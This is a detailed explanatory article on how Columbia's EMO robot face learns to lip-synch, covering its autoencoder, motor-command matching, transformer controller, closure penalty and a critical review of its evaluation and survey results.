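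Press accounts disagree about the language of the videos EMO watched. Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?*, which quotes Lipson at length, reports that EMO watched YouTube only in English, while Live Science reports that it watched people speaking different languages. English fits the paper better, since the abstract describes ten of the tested languages as unseen during training. Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026) doesn't mention YouTube. Like the paper, it describes combining recordings of the robot with AI-generated videos of ideal lip movements.

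Most likely, the announcement credits EMO with what Wav2Lip had already learned and uses "YouTube" loosely to mean online video. The story may also come partly from the 2024 version of the head. Columbia Engineering says the team showed that robot videos of human facial expressions frame by frame so it could learn to predict them. Or the team may have trained another model on YouTube videos and left it out of the paper.

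The published system has no step that would make EMO better at imitating people as it watches them talk, although Hu predicts this improvement in the announcement. However many videos EMO watched, its lip movements would not improve unless someone used the videos to retrain Wav2Lip or replaced it with a better program.

### Sixteen numbers for a face

The robot has to convert each frame of the target video into motor positions. The first step is to describe the frame in a form that makes mouth shapes easy to compare.

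Hu and colleagues tried tracing the outline of the lips as a comparison method, but they point out that it misses the teeth. An open mouth with the teeth showing can have nearly the same outline as one with the teeth hidden, yet viewers use the teeth to tell an *f* from an *a*. EMO's variational autoencoder (VAE) works from the whole image and learns what to record.

A VAE has two halves. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers called the latent vector, which has 16 entries in EMO's case. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from that list alone, so the list has to contain whatever the decoder needs to draw the face. Because EMO's lips have only ten degrees of freedom, 16 numbers should leave some room for other variation in the pictures, such as the lighting.

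The "variational" part is that the encoder does not give one exact value for each entry. It gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the computer picks a value at random from that range:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. With a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1, for example, the decoder usually receives a number between 0.5 and 0.7.

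Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{a}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2 + \frac{b}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

The first part, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared difference between the image's *P* pixel values, $x_p$, and their rebuilt values, $\hat{x}_p$. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler penalty, measures how far the encoder's ranges are from the standard bell curve. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this kind of network and gave the penalty in this form. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two parts.

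An entry with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information because it is the same for every image. Narrowing the spread to 0.1 raises the penalty to 1.81, and also moving the mean to 3 raises it to 6.31. Encoding a feature precisely is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the rebuilt picture enough to outweigh the added penalty.

Without the penalty, the encoder could shrink every spread to almost nothing and scatter the images far apart. The decoder could then memorize each image separately, and neighboring codes might represent very different faces. The penalty makes each image occupy a small cloud of possible codes, and neighboring clouds overlap. A code from the overlap could have come from either image, so the decoder does well only if the two images look similar. As a result, nearby codes usually represent similar faces, which the matching step relies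 on.

If the penalty is too strong, though, all the clouds merge and the code loses the differences between mouth shapes. Small details disappear first. Suppose the image is 128 pixels wide and 128 high, and the lips should be closed but the decoder draws a gap 40 pixels long and 2 pixels high. If those 80 pixels are wrong by half the brightness scale, the average squared error is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.5^2}{128^2} \approx 0.0012$$

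Making the whole picture 3.5 percent too bright would give the same error. A viewer would hardly notice the extra brightness but would see at once that the robot's lips didn't close on the *m*.

This problem led Prajwal and colleagues to add their expert. Hu and colleagues use a pixel comparison for EMO's VAE and describe no equivalent of the expert. A tight crop around the mouth would help, because the lips would fill more of the image. Hu and colleagues later add a penalty for poor lip closure when they train the facial action transformer, but it can't restore details the code has already lost.

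### Real and synthetic faces in one code

The team trained the VAE in two stages, first on the 20,000 real frames alone, then on a mixture of those frames and 5,173 synthetic ones. The synthetic frames made up about a fifth of the mixture and, at 30 frames a second, amount to just under three minutes of speech.

Real and synthetic images have to share a code because only the real ones come with the motor commands that produced them. A synthetic frame shows the shape that EMO should make. The robot can get a command for that shape only if the encoder gives real and synthetic images of the same mouth shape nearly the same 16 numbers.

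An encoder trained only on real photographs may not do this. Prajwal and colleagues acknowledge that Wav2Lip's mouths can be slightly blurry. Suppose the code has two numbers, one for how far the mouth is open and one for how sharp the picture is. If blur changes only the second number, the search for the nearest real frame still works, because every real frame is too sharp by about the same amount. But if blur also makes closed lips look slightly parted, the first number shifts too, and the search returns a command that leaves the mouth open. Even a shift in sharpness alone could cause errors in the facial action transformer, because it would receive codes unlike any in its training data.

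The second stage could also rearrange the code. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues kept the first-stage VAE as a reference and aimed to minimize the distance between its codes and those of the new VAE. Their description of the loss includes only the reconstruction and Kullback-Leibler terms, so it is unclear whether they used this distance in training or only to check the result.

Keeping the old codes in place also doesn't guarantee that a synthetic *m* lands next to a real *m*. If the first-stage VAE put the synthetic *m* in the wrong place, copying its codes would preserve the mistake. A direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would need pairs of real and synthetic images with the same mouth shape. A person could make these pairs by matching a few hundred frames by eye, but that would bring back some of the hand labeling that the method avoids.

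### The search for the nearest real face

With a shared code, the computer can look for motor commands that suit speech. It encodes a synthetic frame $X'_t$ as $L'_t$ and measures the distance to the code $L_i$ of every real frame. It then picks the closest:

$$d(L'_t, L_i) = \lVert L'_t - L_i \rVert_2, \qquad L^* = \arg\min_{L_i} d(L'_t, L_i)$$

The distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance in 16 dimensions. The computer saves the closest real frame's motor command as a "speech-relevant" command. Comparing all 5,173 synthetic frames with all 20,000 real ones takes about 103 million distance calculations, which is a small job for a modern computer.

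Two numbers per face are enough to see how this works. Say the target frame from "purpose" has the code (0.6, 0.2), and there are three real frames to choose from:

| Real frame | Code | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.14 |
| B | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| C | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.78 |

For frame A, the calculation is

$$\sqrt{(0.6 - 0.5)^2 + (0.2 - 0.1)^2} = \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$$

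Frame A is the closest, so the computer keeps its command. With two motors, as in the earlier toy example, the command might be 0.40 for the jaw and 0.70 for the corners of the mouth.

The match is not exact, and searching the same three frames again would give the same answer. This is where noise comes in. The computer adds small random amounts to the command, the robot makes the resulting faces, and the camera records them:

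| New command (jaw, corners) | Code of the new picture | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| (0.43, 0.68) | (0.57, 0.17) | 0.04 |
| (0.36, 0.75) | (0.44, 0.12) | 0.18 |
| (0.41, 0.61) | (0.52, 0.05) | 0.17 |

Two of the three changes made the match worse, but the computer keeps only the best one. The closest distance has fallen from 0.14 to 0.04, and the next round can start from the new command. Hu and colleagues ran four rounds and judged the resulting movements close to those of human speech.

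This account fills in a detail missing from the paper. Hu and colleagues write that they added Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to "the data", but they don't specify whether they changed the commands, the images or the codes. The robot could discover new mouth shapes only if noise were added to the commands and new recordings were then made. Noise in the codes would just make the search pick different frames from the same collection.

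Very small noise won't take the robot far from where it began in four rounds, while very large noise makes each round almost as random as the original babbling. A common solution is to start with large noise and reduce it each round, but the paper doesn't describe a schedule.

### Where the match goes wrong

The computer always finds a nearest match, even when it is a poor one. Suppose the target has the code (1.3, 0.3), but the motors can't produce a first number above 1.0. Frame B is now the closest, at a distance of 0.41, and the computer saves its command just as it would for a perfect match. More rounds of noise may bring the distance down to 0.3 but never below it, because the face can't make up the remaining difference.

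Using EMO's own face in the target video makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The target has EMO's skin and lips, but Wav2Lip learned its movements from people and has no information about EMO's motors. It can generate a tighter pout than the corners of EMO's mouth can form, or close the lips faster than the servos can turn. A slightly weaker pout still looks like a *w*, but lips that don't quite meet are a more serious problem because viewers may no longer see an *m* or a *p*.

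A simple safeguard would be to reject any match beyond a maximum distance, but Hu and colleagues don't mention such a limit. It would also miss any Wav2Lip mistakes that EMO can reproduce, because those matches would be close.

The distance also weights all 16 numbers equally. Suppose the first number in the two-number example describes the lips and the second mostly reflects the lighting. A real frame with the code (0.62, 0.45) has almost exactly the right lips for the target (0.6, 0.2), but its distance is 0.25, so frame A is chosen at 0.14 even though its lips fit less well. Keeping the lights and camera fixed during babbling would reduce this problem, as would giving more weight to the numbers that change when the lips move.

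The search handles each frame separately, which can make the mouth jump because quite different commands can close the lips. For example, real frame P might have the code (0.55, 0.20) with the jaw at 0.1, and real frame Q the code (0.66, 0.20) with the jaw at 0.4. A target at (0.60, 0.20) is closer to P, but if the next target is (0.62, 0.20), Q is closer. The picture has hardly changed, yet the jaw has to move almost a third of its range in a thirtieth of a second. A controller also needs the motors' current positions to choose the next command sensibly.

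## How a target image becomes motor commands

EMO's facial action transformer, which Hu and colleagues also call the Robot Inverse Transformer, uses the most recent commands and the next mouth shape to avoid the jumps of a frame-by-frame search. In *ROSE*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retrained it on a different robot.

### Two past commands and two target frames

A transformer is a type of neural network for sequences, best known from language models such as ChatGPT. EMO's has two halves. The encoder receives the last two motor commands, and the decoder receives the latent vectors (the VAE's 16-number codes) of the current target frame and the next one. The output is a command for each of those two frames:

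$$(A_{t-2},\, A_{t-1},\, L_t,\, L_{t+1}) \;\rightarrow\; (\hat{A}_t,\, \hat{A}_{t+1})$$

The hats mark predictions. If each command covers the ten lip motors, 52 numbers go in and 20 come out. This arrangement comes from the caption to the paper's network diagram. The main text is less consistent, and in one place has the decoder using two future latent vectors as well as the current one.

The network combines its inputs by attention. For each item in a sequence, it scores every item's relevance to that item, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the items in those proportions. If the two past commands score 2 and 0, for example, they get weights of about 88 and 12 percent. Training determines how the network computes the scores.

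Blending alone ignores the order of the commands, which determines the direction of movement. Jaw commands of 0.2 and then 0.4 move the jaw one way, and the reverse order moves it back. Positional encoding preserves the order by adding a different pattern of numbers to each place in the sequence.

Attention has only four items to combine, so a plain network given the same 52 numbers might do nearly as well. Hu and colleagues don't report trying one, so it is unclear how much EMO gains from the transformer and how much from the extra inputs.

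During training, the network receives the codes of two consecutive babbling frames and the two commands that preceded them, and learns to reproduce the commands recorded with those frames. When EMO speaks, codes from the target video replace the codes of the babbling frames, and the network's own earlier output replaces the recorded input commands.

The second replacement is risky because a mistake in one command becomes part of the input for the next, a problem roboticists call compounding error. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that predicting several future commands at once, known as action chunking, reduces this error. EMO's network predicts two commands at a time, but Hu and colleagues don't say whether the robot carries out both or replaces the second with a new prediction one frame later.

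### Why working frame by frame causes jitter

Consider a toy mouth in which one motor opens the jaw by *a* and another raises the lower lip by *u*. The gap between the lips is

$$\text{gap} = a - \tfrac{1}{2}u^2$$

and the mouth is closed when this is zero or less. The square is there because soft skin may barely move at first, as Affetto's did.

The command (0, 0) closes this mouth by keeping the jaw up. The command (0.5, 1) also closes it, with the jaw halfway down and the lower lip fully raised. Suppose the two closed mouths look the same in a picture. An inverse model that receives only the picture must output the same command for both. If it outputs the average of the two commands, (0.25, 0.5), the mouth has a gap of 0.125.

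A network trained to minimize squared errors tends toward that average. EMO's network is trained on absolute errors, which favor the median, so it tends toward whichever command is more common. In the toy mouth, that at least closes the lips. But suppose (0, 0) accounts for 51 percent of the recorded examples resembling one target frame and 49 percent of those resembling the next. Although the two frames are almost identical, the best command switches from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and the jaw jerks through half its range. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of jitter to a "discrete inverse model" and report much smoother speech than in their previous work.

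The network uses the past commands to break the tie. If the last two were both (0.5, 1), most recorded sequences with that history will continue somewhere near (0.5, 1), so the network will predict a command near there too. This works only if the motors moved gradually during babbling. If they jumped to an unrelated position at every frame, the past commands wouldn't help predict the next one. The paper doesn't describe how quickly the commands changed.

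The history also helps with hysteresis, because a single picture can't show whether a half-open mouth is opening or closing. The mouth can look the same in both cases but may need different commands. In the Affetto curves from earlier, the skin reaches its halfway point at a command of 153 when the command is rising and 103 when it is falling.

The network receives the next target frame as well as the current one, which helps it compensate for lag. If the jaw runs one frame behind its commands, the network can learn to send each command one frame early. At 30 frames a second, this makes up for at most 33 milliseconds of lag.

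Kadam and Parsa note that robot controllers trained on long histories can learn to rely on cues that don't cause the right action. EMO's network could, for instance, learn to continue the last movement and rely too little on the target. A history of only two commands reduces this problem, but it also limits how much the network can correct for, since the skin's position may depend on what the motors did before that.

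Other robots achieve smoothness more directly. Fu and colleagues limit each motor's position and speed before sending a command. Li and colleagues measure smoothness as mean absolute jerk, which is how fast acceleration changes on average. Hu and colleagues judge jitter by eye, so they have no measurement to support their claim of smoother movement.

### Can a silicone face run backward?

Half of the network's 40,000 training frames are the original 20,000 played in reverse. When the jaw lags behind its commands, the reversed frames pair pictures with commands differently from the originals. Suppose the jaw is one frame behind, and its opening shrinks from 0.6 in one picture to 0.5 in the next. In an original recording, the command paired with the first picture is 0.5, because the next picture shows its effect. In a reversed recording of the jaw opening, the paired command is 0.7, because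 the jaw was actually moving from 0.6 to 0.7.

The past commands also differ, at 0.7 and 0.6 in the real recording and 0.9 and 0.8 in the reversed one, so the network may be able to tell the two cases apart. But then part of its training is on a kind of movement EMO can't perform.

Reversal is a common trick in robotics. *RESTA* (2026) lists uses from the gaits of four-legged robots to handling objects, along with research on how it fails when a movement is physically irreversible. EMO has one advantage because its commands are positions. A robot arm that pushed a block to the right needs a new action when the recording is reversed, whereas a command such as "jaw at 0.4" can stay paired with the same picture in either direction.

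*Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one network to work out the action for each reversed step and a forward model to predict the result. It leaves the step out of the training data if the prediction is too far from the recorded state. This check is needed because flipping the sign of an action doesn't work when objects touch or respond nonlinearly, and closing lips do both. The reversed frames are therefore least reliable around *b*, *p* and *m*. Hu and colleagues report no filter of this kind.

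Silicones vary in how reversibly they deform. *External Photoreflective Tactile Sensing Based on Surface Deformation Measurement* (2025) describes a silicone-rubber sensor whose output lagged behind the applied force by an amount that depended on speed. Readings during loading and unloading differed by up to about 6 to 8 percent of full scale. In *Ground truth force distribution for learning-based tactile sensing* (2019), stretching speed had almost no effect on the stiffer of two silicones, while the softer one's response depended on both speed and age. Hu and colleagues don't name the silicone in EMO's skin.

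These effects are small compared with the hysteresis in Affetto's face, so friction and play in the mechanism probably matter more than the rubber. A reversed recording may be a reasonable approximation for slow movements with the mouth open, but it is much harder to justify for a quick closure.

### A penalty for lips that don't close

During training, a loss function scores each prediction, and the network adjusts itself to lower the score. The first part of EMO's loss is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted commands and the recorded ones:

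$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lvert A_t - \hat{A}_t \rvert$$

The second part concerns the three motors that matter most for closing the mouth, which have the numbers 0 (upper lip), 1 (lower lip) and 4 (jaw):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{closure}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left[ k_0 \max(0, \hat{A}_{t,0} - A_{t,0}) + k_1 \max(0, A_{t,1} - \hat{A}_{t,1}) + k_2 \max(0, A_{t,4} - \hat{A}_{t,4}) \right]$$

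The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{closure}}$. The constants $k_0$, $k_1$, $k_2$ and λ set the strength of the penalty, and the paper gives no values for them.

Each "max" makes the penalty one-sided, adding extra only for errors in one direction. The upper lip's term has the opposite sign from the other two because the upper lip moves down to close the mouth, while the lower lip and jaw move up. This implies that the upper lip's number falls as the mouth closes and the other two numbers rise, so the jaw's scale runs in the opposite direction from the toy mouth's.

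Here is one frame with invented numbers:

| Motor | Recorded command | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Lower lip | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Jaw | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both predictions miss by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 on the three motors, so each has a mean absolute error of about 0.067. Prediction 1 leaves the mouth too open, so it also gets a closure penalty. If all three *k*s are 1, that penalty is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, and with λ at 2/3, the total loss is 0.20. Prediction 2 closes the mouth too tightly and gets no penalty, so its total loss stays at 0.067, a third of Prediction 1's.

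This also helps with closed lips, which look much the same in pictures however hard they are pressed together. Suppose the recordings contain jaw commands of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 equally often, all with the same picture of closed lips. The table adds up the errors against all three for each answer the network might give:

| Network's answer | Absolute error alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
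| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The penalty changes the best answer from the middle command to the firmest closure, which leaves some margin if the skin has shifted. It has this effect only when the network is uncertain because more than one command fits the picture.

Hu and colleagues introduce the penalty to close the lips on *b*, *p* and *m*. But the babbling recordings contain no sound, so nothing in them marks a frame as a *b*. As printed, the formula applies to every frame, including those with the mouth wide open. When the right opening for an *a* is uncertain, the penalty therefore favors a slightly smaller one. This is probably worthwhile, since viewers notice an *m* with open lips more quickly than an *a* with the mouth slightly too closed.

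The penalty also builds a human preference about speech into a system that Hu and colleagues describe as working "without predefined movements". People decided that lip closure matters more than other details. They also specified which motors produce it and in which direction those motors should err, but did none of this for the pout or the bitten lip.

Their description is still accurate if taken literally, because the penalty contains no movement, timing or list of sounds. Li's robot, by contrast, has a stored movement for *b*, *p* and *m* and looks it up whenever one of them occurs. Every learning system needs someone to choose what counts as an error, and this choice is mild. Columbia Engineering goes further and writes that the robot learned "rather than via rules", which is too strong for a network whose designers singled out three motors for special treatment. Hu and colleagues don't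 report a version trained without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

### An inverse self-model

Both parts of the loss compare commands with commands, without checking what the face would look like. In the toy mouth, suppose the recorded command is (0, 0), with the lips closed. A prediction of (0.5, 1) produces exactly the right picture but has a mean absolute error of 0.75. A prediction of (0.1, 0) leaves the mouth open by 0.1 but gets a lower loss, because its error is only 0.05.

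Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier methods, including the 2024 EMO's, in *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots*. Their robot, Pengrui, also learns from random commands, but they train two networks. They train a forward model first, then freeze it and use it to train the inverse model. The inverse model outputs a command, the forward model predicts the resulting expression, and the loss includes the difference between the predicted and target expressions. They also keep the command error in the loss, with equal weight. Under this loss, (0.5, 1) would be at much less of a disadvantage.

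EMO's facial action transformer is a self-model in the lab's broad sense, but it is only an inverse model, so it can't predict how the face will look after a given command. The VAE's decoder can generate images of EMO's face from a latent vector, but not from a motor command.

The published system also does not check the result. The network's history contains the commands it sent, not the positions the motors reached, and the network receives no camera image of the real face while EMO speaks. If the jaw motor jammed, the network would keep sending commands as if the jaw were moving. With a forward model, the computer could compare the predicted face with a camera image and detect the problem.

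### What "VLA" means here

Columbia Engineering calls EMO's way of learning to control its face a "vision-to-action" language model, or VLA. The phrase doesn't appear in the paper. In robotics, VLA normally stands for vision-language-action model. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a model that output robot actions as text. Its developers took a network already trained on images and language from the web and trained it further on robot movements. Someone can show a robot with such a model a kitchen table and tell it to pick up the apple.

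*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a VLA as a model that must take both images and natural-language instructions as input. EMO's transformer receives no language. A sentence reaches it only as a series of mouth shapes, so it would treat nonsense syllables the same way. "Vision-to-action model" would be a fair description of the transformer. EMO's network does share some techniques with VLAs, such as predicting several commands at once.

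### Lips that move before the sound

Hu and colleagues list early lip movement, which starts 80 to 300 milliseconds before the sound, as one of the system's limits. At 30 frames a second, that is about two to nine frames. EMO's transformer looks one frame ahead, so it can't prepare for a mouth shape further off unless the target video already shows the lips starting to move.

One of the studies they cite, *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech* (Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues, 2009), used recordings that tracked markers on speakers' lips 146 times a second. For consonants made with the lips, the mouth started to move 100 to 300 milliseconds before the voice began.

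In *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech on Auditory*, Schwartz and Savariaux (2014) object that such long leads are typical only after a pause. They compare speech after a pause to a hammer, whose downward swing is visible before it makes a noise. But in the middle of *apa*, closing the lips changes the sound almost immediately. They recorded a French speaker saying syllables separately and in a chain. In separate syllables, the lips led the sound by 200 to 400 milliseconds. In the chain, the lips led the change in loudness by an average of 35 milliseconds when closing and not at all when opening.

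A robot may not need to look far ahead for lip closures in the middle of a sentence, apart from allowing for slow motors. The start of a sentence and lip rounding are harder. Schwartz and Savariaux note that when several consonants come between an *i* and a *u*, the lips can start rounding 100 to 300 milliseconds before the *u*, because the consonants leave them free to move.

Lipson said in the announcement that the team had particular trouble with hard sounds like *b* and puckered ones like *w*. The closure penalty doesn't help with *w*, and a short look-ahead could also explain part of the trouble with that sound. The trouble with *b* is more puzzling because the penalty is meant for such sounds. The motors may be too slow, or the lips in the target video may not close fully.

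Sending every command 150 milliseconds early would not fix the timing, because the lips would then close too soon for a *p* in mid-sentence. A longer look-ahead is easy to provide when the whole target video exists before EMO speaks. But random babbling doesn't show when a speaker starts to round the lips for a *u*. To learn that, the network needs recordings of speech, such as the matched data that Hu and colleagues propose for their extra module.

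## How well the lips match speech, and what the tests leave out

Hu and colleagues tested EMO on single words, three English passages and sentences in eleven languages. They then asked 1,300 people to compare its lip movements with those from two simpler methods.

The team picked 26 single words that are hard for a robot's mouth to form. *Mama* and *papa* need the lips to close twice in quick succession, *blue* goes almost straight from closed lips to rounded ones, and *far* needs the mouth to stay open without trembling. Hu and colleagues report smooth transitions with no visible lag, but they give no measurements for this test. They also wrongly write that plosives such as the *t* in *cat* require the lips to close. The tongue makes a *t*, so a robot that closed its lips there would look wrong.

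### Three passages and a score

The passages do come with measurements. ChatGPT wrote three of them, with 31, 35 and 36 words. EMO spoke each one in front of a camera, and the autoencoder reduced every frame of the recording, and the matching frame of the target video, to 16 numbers. The error for frame *t* is the mean squared difference between the two lists:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} (L_{t,j} - L'_{t,j})^2$$

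Here $L_t$ is the code of the real face and $L'_t$ is the code of the target. If all 16 numbers are off by 0.1, the error is 0.01. The table gives the average over all the frames in a passage:

| Method | Passage 1 (327 frames) | Passage 2 (702 frames) | Passage 3 (444 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
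| Landmark matching | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random commands | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Jaw driven by loudness | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

For each target frame, landmark matching uses the real frame with the closest lip outline. The random commands come from the same 20,000 frames. In the two shifted versions, the robot's movements are out of sync with the target.

EMO's method had by far the lowest error, at 2 to 3 percent of the error for random commands. Landmark matching did somewhat worse than movements half a second out of step, and the loudness-driven jaw did worst of all.

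Hu and colleagues give the smaller time shift as 0.033 seconds in their table and when they introduce it, but as 0.33 seconds when they discuss the results. The first figure must be right, because it equals one frame at 30 frames a second, and a shift of 0.33 seconds should produce an error much closer to the one for half a second.

The slip matters because the researchers conclude that even this shift causes noticeable errors. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, television viewers start to notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. Viewers would easily notice a shift of 330 milliseconds, but probably not one of 33. Yet a 33-millisecond shift makes the score about four times worse.

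### What a low error can hide

The score measures how closely the robot's lips match those in a synthetic video, not those of a person speaking. Hu and colleagues call the target movements "ground truth" in their notes on statistics, but Wav2Lip generated them. If Wav2Lip leaves the lips open on an *m* and EMO copies the mistake perfectly, the measured error is zero.

The comparison also favors EMO's method because its network chooses commands based on the same 16 numbers that are used to compute the score. Landmark matching aims for a similar outline instead, and the loudness method doesn't use the target video.

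The score may also miss a constant delay between the voice and the lips. A shift of one frame raises the error so much that the team must have lined up the recording and the target very precisely, but they don't explain how. If they shifted the recording until it fitted best, a mouth that ran 100 milliseconds behind the voice throughout would score as well as one that was on time, although many viewers would notice the delay.

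An average can also hide failures on the sounds that matter most. In the third passage, the lips close 14 times, for only a few frames each time. Suppose 22 of the 444 frames had an error of 0.04, close to the worst in that passage, and all the others had an error of 0.0122. The average would be 0.0136 and the standard deviation 0.0060. The published figures are 0.0136 and 0.0062, so every closure could have had at least one bad frame.

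The bad frames may be elsewhere, but we can't tell from Hu and colleagues' figures because they don't report errors by sound. Small gaps between the lips may not produce a large error, because an autoencoder trained on whole pictures can lose such details.

### Eleven languages, one sentence each

For the language test, EMO spoke one sentence each in French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. It also spoke English in two voices, a woman's and an older man's. The average error for every other language fell within one standard deviation of the average for the English sentence in the woman's voice. The errors for Russian and Chinese varied slightly more than the rest.

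This standard is generous. In the third English passage, the standard deviation is 46 percent of the average error. If errors in the language test's English sentence varied by a similar proportion, another language could have an average error 46 percent higher and still count as equal.

Hu and colleagues use the number of video frames as the sample size, which makes the test look larger than it is. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and hundreds of frames from one Russian sentence are little evidence of how well the lips would match another. To compare languages, the team would need many sentences and several voices in each language.

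Wav2Lip, not EMO, determines how the lips should move in Arabic or Korean. A low error means EMO can reproduce the mouth shapes Wav2Lip draws for an Arabic recording. This is useful to know because another language might have needed shapes outside EMO's range. But Wav2Lip was trained on British television, and if it draws English-looking mouth shapes for Arabic, EMO still scores well by copying them.

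Nautilus reported that the robot could "convincingly utter" ten languages. The survey used only English, so it didn't test whether speakers of those languages found the robot convincing. There is also no published score for how well the lips match the song.

### What 1,300 viewers chose

Hu's team cut the three English passages into 13 clips of two to seven seconds. They recruited 1,300 people through Amazon's crowd-work service, and each person judged one clip, so every clip received 100 votes. The top of the screen showed a computer-made video of EMO's face speaking the words. Three recordings of the real robot appeared below it, one using EMO's method, one using loudness and one using landmark matching. All four videos played at the same time, five times, and people could replay them before choosing the best of the three recordings.

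EMO's method won 812 votes (62.5 percent), the loudness method 301 (23.2 percent), and landmark matching 187 (14.4 percent). Random choices would have given each about a third, and with this many votes, luck can't explain the difference.

Hu and colleagues give two main reasons for showing a reference video. A robot's face differs from a human one, and non-experts interpreted the task inconsistently without a reference. Using EMO's own face in the reference also let viewers concentrate on the movement. The researchers don't present the reference as a perfect standard, and they suggest further studies without one.

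The reference affects what the result means, though. The researchers write that people picked the robot that most closely matched the reference. But according to the caption of their screenshot, the question on the screen was which lips were most accurately synchronized with the audio. Someone comparing the robots with the reference could have ignored the sound.

The survey didn't include any other learned method. Hu and colleagues explain that judging lip movement is complex, that no established measure exists, and that they wanted to find out whether their method improved on simpler ones. The survey answers that question, but it doesn't show how realistic EMO looks, because a robot can be the best of three and still look odd.

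They also say, incorrectly, that no earlier research on robot lips had reported human studies. Ishi and colleagues had people rate the naturalness of an android's lips in 2012.

Landmark matching came second on the error score, with only about half to two-thirds of the loudness method's error, but the loudness method came second in viewers' choices. One likely reason is that the score treats each frame separately. Landmark matching can jump from one roughly correct shape to another, while a jaw that follows the voice at least moves in time with it. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this difference in ranking, but it is a good reason not to treat lower error as proof of more convincing speech.

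### Clips, gender and age

EMO's method came first on all 13 clips, with 54 to 72 percent of the votes. It averaged 67.6 percent on five clips that Hu and colleagues describe as rich in lip closures and rounding, and 57.4 percent on five with more fricatives (hissing sounds such as *f* and *s*) and open vowels. The researchers conclude that their method helps most when the lips need precise shapes.

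The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. The first group consists of the five clips on which EMO's method did best, and the second of the five on which it did worst. Two clips have identical descriptions in the team's list of sounds, but one is in the first group with 72 percent and the other is in the second with 60 percent.

With 100 votes per clip, chance typically moves a clip's result by about five points. Even if viewers' preferences were the same for every clip, the best five clips would score about nine points higher than the worst five on average. The observed gap was ten points, which is close to what chance would produce. The survey shows that viewers preferred EMO's method, but not that their preference was stronger for some sounds than for others.

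The votes also differ by gender, which the paper lists but doesn't discuss:

| Choice | Women (703) | Men (595) |
|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 54.6% | 71.6% |
| Loudness | 26.0% | 19.8% |
| Landmark matching | 19.3% | 8.6% |

A gap of 17 points is too large to be chance in a survey of this size, and men and women seem unlikely to perceive lips so differently. Replacing 44 percent of the men's votes with random clicks would give 54.6, 25.8 and 19.6 percent, almost exactly the women's figures. A batch of careless or automated accounts that all entered the same gender could produce this pattern, but so could other things, such as men and women judging different clips. Hu and colleagues mention no attention check that would help explain it. If many of the votes were random, the true preference for EMO's method is stronger than 62.5 percent.

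Hu and colleagues describe the age groups as balanced, but only 21 of the 1,300 people were over 45. That is a weakness for a robot whose possible uses include elder care.

### Are the lips really closed?

The paper reports that EMO "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape" for the *m* in *grandma* and the *b* in *blue*. But in Columbia Engineering's announcement, Lipson said the robot had trouble with *b* and *w*.

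Both statements could be true. EMO may close its lips properly in single words but miss some closures in running speech, when the motors have less time. Or it may close them in the examples the team chose to show but not in others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "far from perfect". One improvement they propose is a loss function that better reflects the kind of match people care about most.

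The team could settle this without a synthetic target by filming every *b*, *p* and *m* in the three passages, measuring the gap between the lips, and reporting how often it closed. They could do the same for *w* by measuring how far the lips push forward.

### A retest on another robot

In November 2026, Fu and colleagues compared EMO's method with their own system, ROSE, on their robot. The robot has 34 motors for the face and neck, and many of them pull the skin with tendons that run through flexible sheaths. EMO's lips move on rigid linkages, so the two faces are fairly different.

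The researchers retrained EMO's network on 129,431 frames, more than six times as many as Hu's team used. They then tested both systems on three clips of one actor whose recordings they had kept out of training. Each clip lasts about four seconds. The errors below are again mean squared differences between codes of the robot's mouth and of a synthetic reference:

| Method | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Song |
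|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 0.0158 | 0.0147 | 0.0171 |
| EMO's network | 0.0202 | 0.0169 | 0.0195 |
| Landmark matching | 0.4520 | 0.4034 | 0.4318 |
| Random commands | 0.5985 | 0.5969 | 0.6180 |
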